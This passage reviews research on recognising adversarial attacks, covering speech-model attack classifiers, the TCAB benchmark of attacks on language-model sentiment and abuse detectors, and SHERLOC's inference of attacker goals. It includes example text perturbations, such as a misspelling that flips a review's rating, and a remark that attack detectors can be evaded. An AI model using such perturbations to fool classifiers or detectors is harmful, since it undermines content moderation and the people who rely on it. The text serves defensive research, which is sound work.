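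A second classifier estimated perturbation size fairly well. It sorted recordings by how loud the speech was relative to the perturbation, in steps of 10 decibels, and its errors were usually off by one step. At 60 decibels, where the perturbation's amplitude is a thousandth of the speech's, it labelled 20% of attacked recordings as clean.

The main attack classifier also worked on speaker verification, where the victim model decides whether two recordings come from the same person. Accuracy fell only to 84.6%, although the speakers were new. On attacks against a speech recogniser, which transcribes what people say, accuracy fell to 5%, and the classifier labelled about half of the attacked files as clean. After Villalba and colleagues fitted a new final stage to 100 examples, accuracy on five classes was 50%, where guessing would give 20%. The type of victim model may not be the only cause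 of the drop, because these attacks also used other recordings and another software library.

Attacks on text change letters or words. *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.5 million successful attacks on three language models that detect sentiment or abuse. One attack makes a model rate a negative film review as positive by misspelling "amateurish" as "amateirish". Another replaces the word with "enthusiastic", which changes the review's meaning. In a sample that people checked, only 67.6% of the attacked texts kept their original sentiment or toxicity.

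The best attack classifiers combined a fine-tuned language model with hand-made features, including the victim model's activations and gradients. They chose among 11 attacks and "clean", so random guessing would be 8.3% accurate. For attacks on the language model RoBERTa, their accuracy ranged from 56.7% on Wikipedia comments to 80.4% on tweets about climate change. So text attacks are recognisable too, but these overall accuracies don't show which attacks the classifiers confused.

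### Attacks left out of training

Asthana and colleagues expect many attackers to use public tools for convenience, in which case a defender could train on a known list of attacks. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, also point to standard toolkits, but note that new attacks appear every year.

A classifier can't name an attack it has never seen, though it might recognise the family. Ambati and colleagues tested whether it could by dividing their 13 attacks into two groups, training a classifier on one group and using it to identify the families of the attacks in the other. Its accuracy was 57.2%.

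Guessing at random among three families would be right a third of the time, but always naming the most common family could score higher. If two of four held-out attacks were gradient-based, that strategy would score 50%. The main paper doesn't list the held-out attacks, so 57.2% could be a clear success or barely better than always naming one family.

The speech studies tested unseen attacks in more detail, leaving all three versions of Carlini-Wagner out of training. They report the *equal error rate*, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common. Random guessing gives 50%. When Villalba and colleagues tested whether a system could tell if two recordings contained the same attack, the rate was 12.6% for attacks seen in training and 41.5% for unseen ones.

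A more modest aim is to flag an attack as unfamiliar. Villalba and colleagues did this with an error rate of 19% when every recording had been attacked, and 37.3% when clean recordings were included. *AdvEst* (Joshi, Kataria and colleagues, 2022) lowered the first rate to 9.1% by estimating the perturbation, but the rate with clean recordings was still 38.0%. A defender would therefore first need a reliable way to tell whether a recording had been attacked.

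In the same study, accuracy depended on which perturbations the classifier was trained on. On known attacks, accuracy was 92.2% without extraction and 90.8% when the classifier was trained and tested on estimated perturbations. Training on true perturbations and testing on estimated ones gave 96.3%, though the L1 and L2 versions of PGD were still hard to tell apart.

Detecting an unseen attack is easier than identifying one. In the 2024 speech study, Joshi and colleagues trained a detector to separate attacked recordings from clean ones, leaving one of four attacks out of the training data each time. The detector was 95.5% accurate on FGSM and 85.3% accurate on the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner when each was the attack left out.

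### Different attackers, same perturbation

A defender may care less about the algorithm than about the person using it. SHERLOC, the method of Choi and colleagues, describes an attacker by three components:

- Knowledge is the model that the attacker believes the defender uses.
- Capability is the set of changes the attacker can make.
- The objective is the effect on the model's output that the attacker wants.

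For a linear model, an observed perturbation provably doesn't determine these three components. Whichever two are fixed, some choice of the third makes the same perturbation optimal.

For example, suppose a defender of the four-pixel model observes the perturbation −(0.3, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). The attacker may know the true weights, (3, 1, 1, 1), and find every pixel equally easy to change. But the attacker may also wrongly believe that all four weights are equal, and find the first pixel easier to change than the others. If the difficulty of making a perturbation δ is δ₁²/3 + δ₂² + δ₃² + δ₄², the best attack for that belief also changes the first pixel three times as much as each of the others, so the defender can't tell from the perturbation which explanation is right.

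The general proof describes the attacker's problem with three matrices:

maximise ‖V M δ‖₂, subject to ‖G δ‖₂ ≤ c

M is the model the attacker assumes, V weights the changes in its outputs, and G and the limit c determine which perturbations δ are possible. Substituting β = Gδ turns the constraint into a limit on the length of β, and the attacker then maximises ‖V M G⁻¹ β‖₂. The best β points in the direction that V M G⁻¹ stretches most, which is its leading singular vector.

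Making a chosen δ optimal therefore requires a matrix S that stretches Gδ more than any other direction. If M and G are fixed, setting V = S G M⁻¹ makes V M G⁻¹ equal to S. If V and G are fixed, setting M = V⁻¹ S G does the same. If V and M are fixed, Choi and colleagues choose the capability so that the limit applies to the quantity being maximised. Every perturbation that reaches the limit is then equally good, so δ is only tied for best. A small extra penalty on all other directions would break the tie, except between δ and −δ.

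The first of these steps requires M to have an inverse, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. The four-pixel model has four inputs and one score, so its M has no inverse. In that model, the objective does not affect the perturbation's direction, so no objective could produce a perturbation in any other direction.

### Reproducing attacks without recovering the attacker

SHERLOC searches for the attacker whose optimal perturbations are closest to the observed ones. Choi and colleagues score how well it reproduces the attacks and how well it recovers each component of the attacker. On both scores, 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the starting guess, and a negative score is worse. On a linear model for breast cancer data with 30 inputs, SHERLOC reproduced the attacks perfectly but scored −11.7 for recovering the attacker's capability.

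The next table gives recovery scores on synthetic data. SHERLOC reproduced the attacks with a score of at least 0.95 in every case. For capability in the linear models, it was also given part of the answer, namely how much the attacker's ability varied across directions, but not which directions those were.

| Model | Inputs | Capability | Objective | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
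| Linear | 16 | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02–0.34 |
| Polynomial, degree 2 | 16 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.64–0.72 |

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so further attacks by the same attacker add little information. A polynomial model's gradient changes from input to input, so each attack rules out more explanations. Even so, with 12 inputs, the score for knowledge rose only from 0.46–0.48 after 100 attacks to 0.49–0.50 after 5,000. Recovery was less reliable on real data, where capability scores for polynomial models were only 0.19–0.49 on handwritten digits and −4.4 on the breast cancer data.

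An incorrect inference about the attacker can still be useful for defence. Choi and colleagues trained models to resist the attacker that SHERLOC had inferred, and compared the improvement with that from using the true attacker's details. They summarise the result as about 90–100% of the possible benefit, but individual results range from 89% to 100% for the attacker's knowledge and from 72% to 105% for its objective. On handwritten digits, the inferred knowledge was hardly better than the starting guess but gave 95–97% of the benefit.

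However, the possible benefit was often small. In the classification tests, it was an increase of 0.02 to 0.065 in the probability of the correct label, so even achieving all of it would be a modest gain. For capability, it was generally too small to measure.

### What the name of an attack reveals

The theorem doesn't imply that named algorithms can't be told apart on deep networks. It allows any combination of knowledge, capability and objective, whereas an attack classifier only has to distinguish a short list of algorithms. Its maximum accuracy depends on how much those algorithms' outputs overlap, which the theorem doesn't address.

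The theorem also assumes that the attacker finds the optimal perturbation. If a problem has only one solution, two algorithms that solve it exactly will return the same perturbation. On deep networks, attack algorithms usually stop short of the optimum, and their errors can help a classifier tell them apart.

Correctly identifying the algorithm may still reveal little about the attacker. In a transfer-based attack, for example, the attacker may run PGD on a substitute model. The label "gradient-based" would be correct, but it would not show that the attacker had the victim model's gradients. Similarly, in the text benchmark, Asthana and colleagues give one label to two implementations of TextBugger, although one needs full access to the victim model and the other only queries it.

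Attack classifiers are themselves networks that an attacker can fool, and these recognition studies did not test attackers who try to hide their method.
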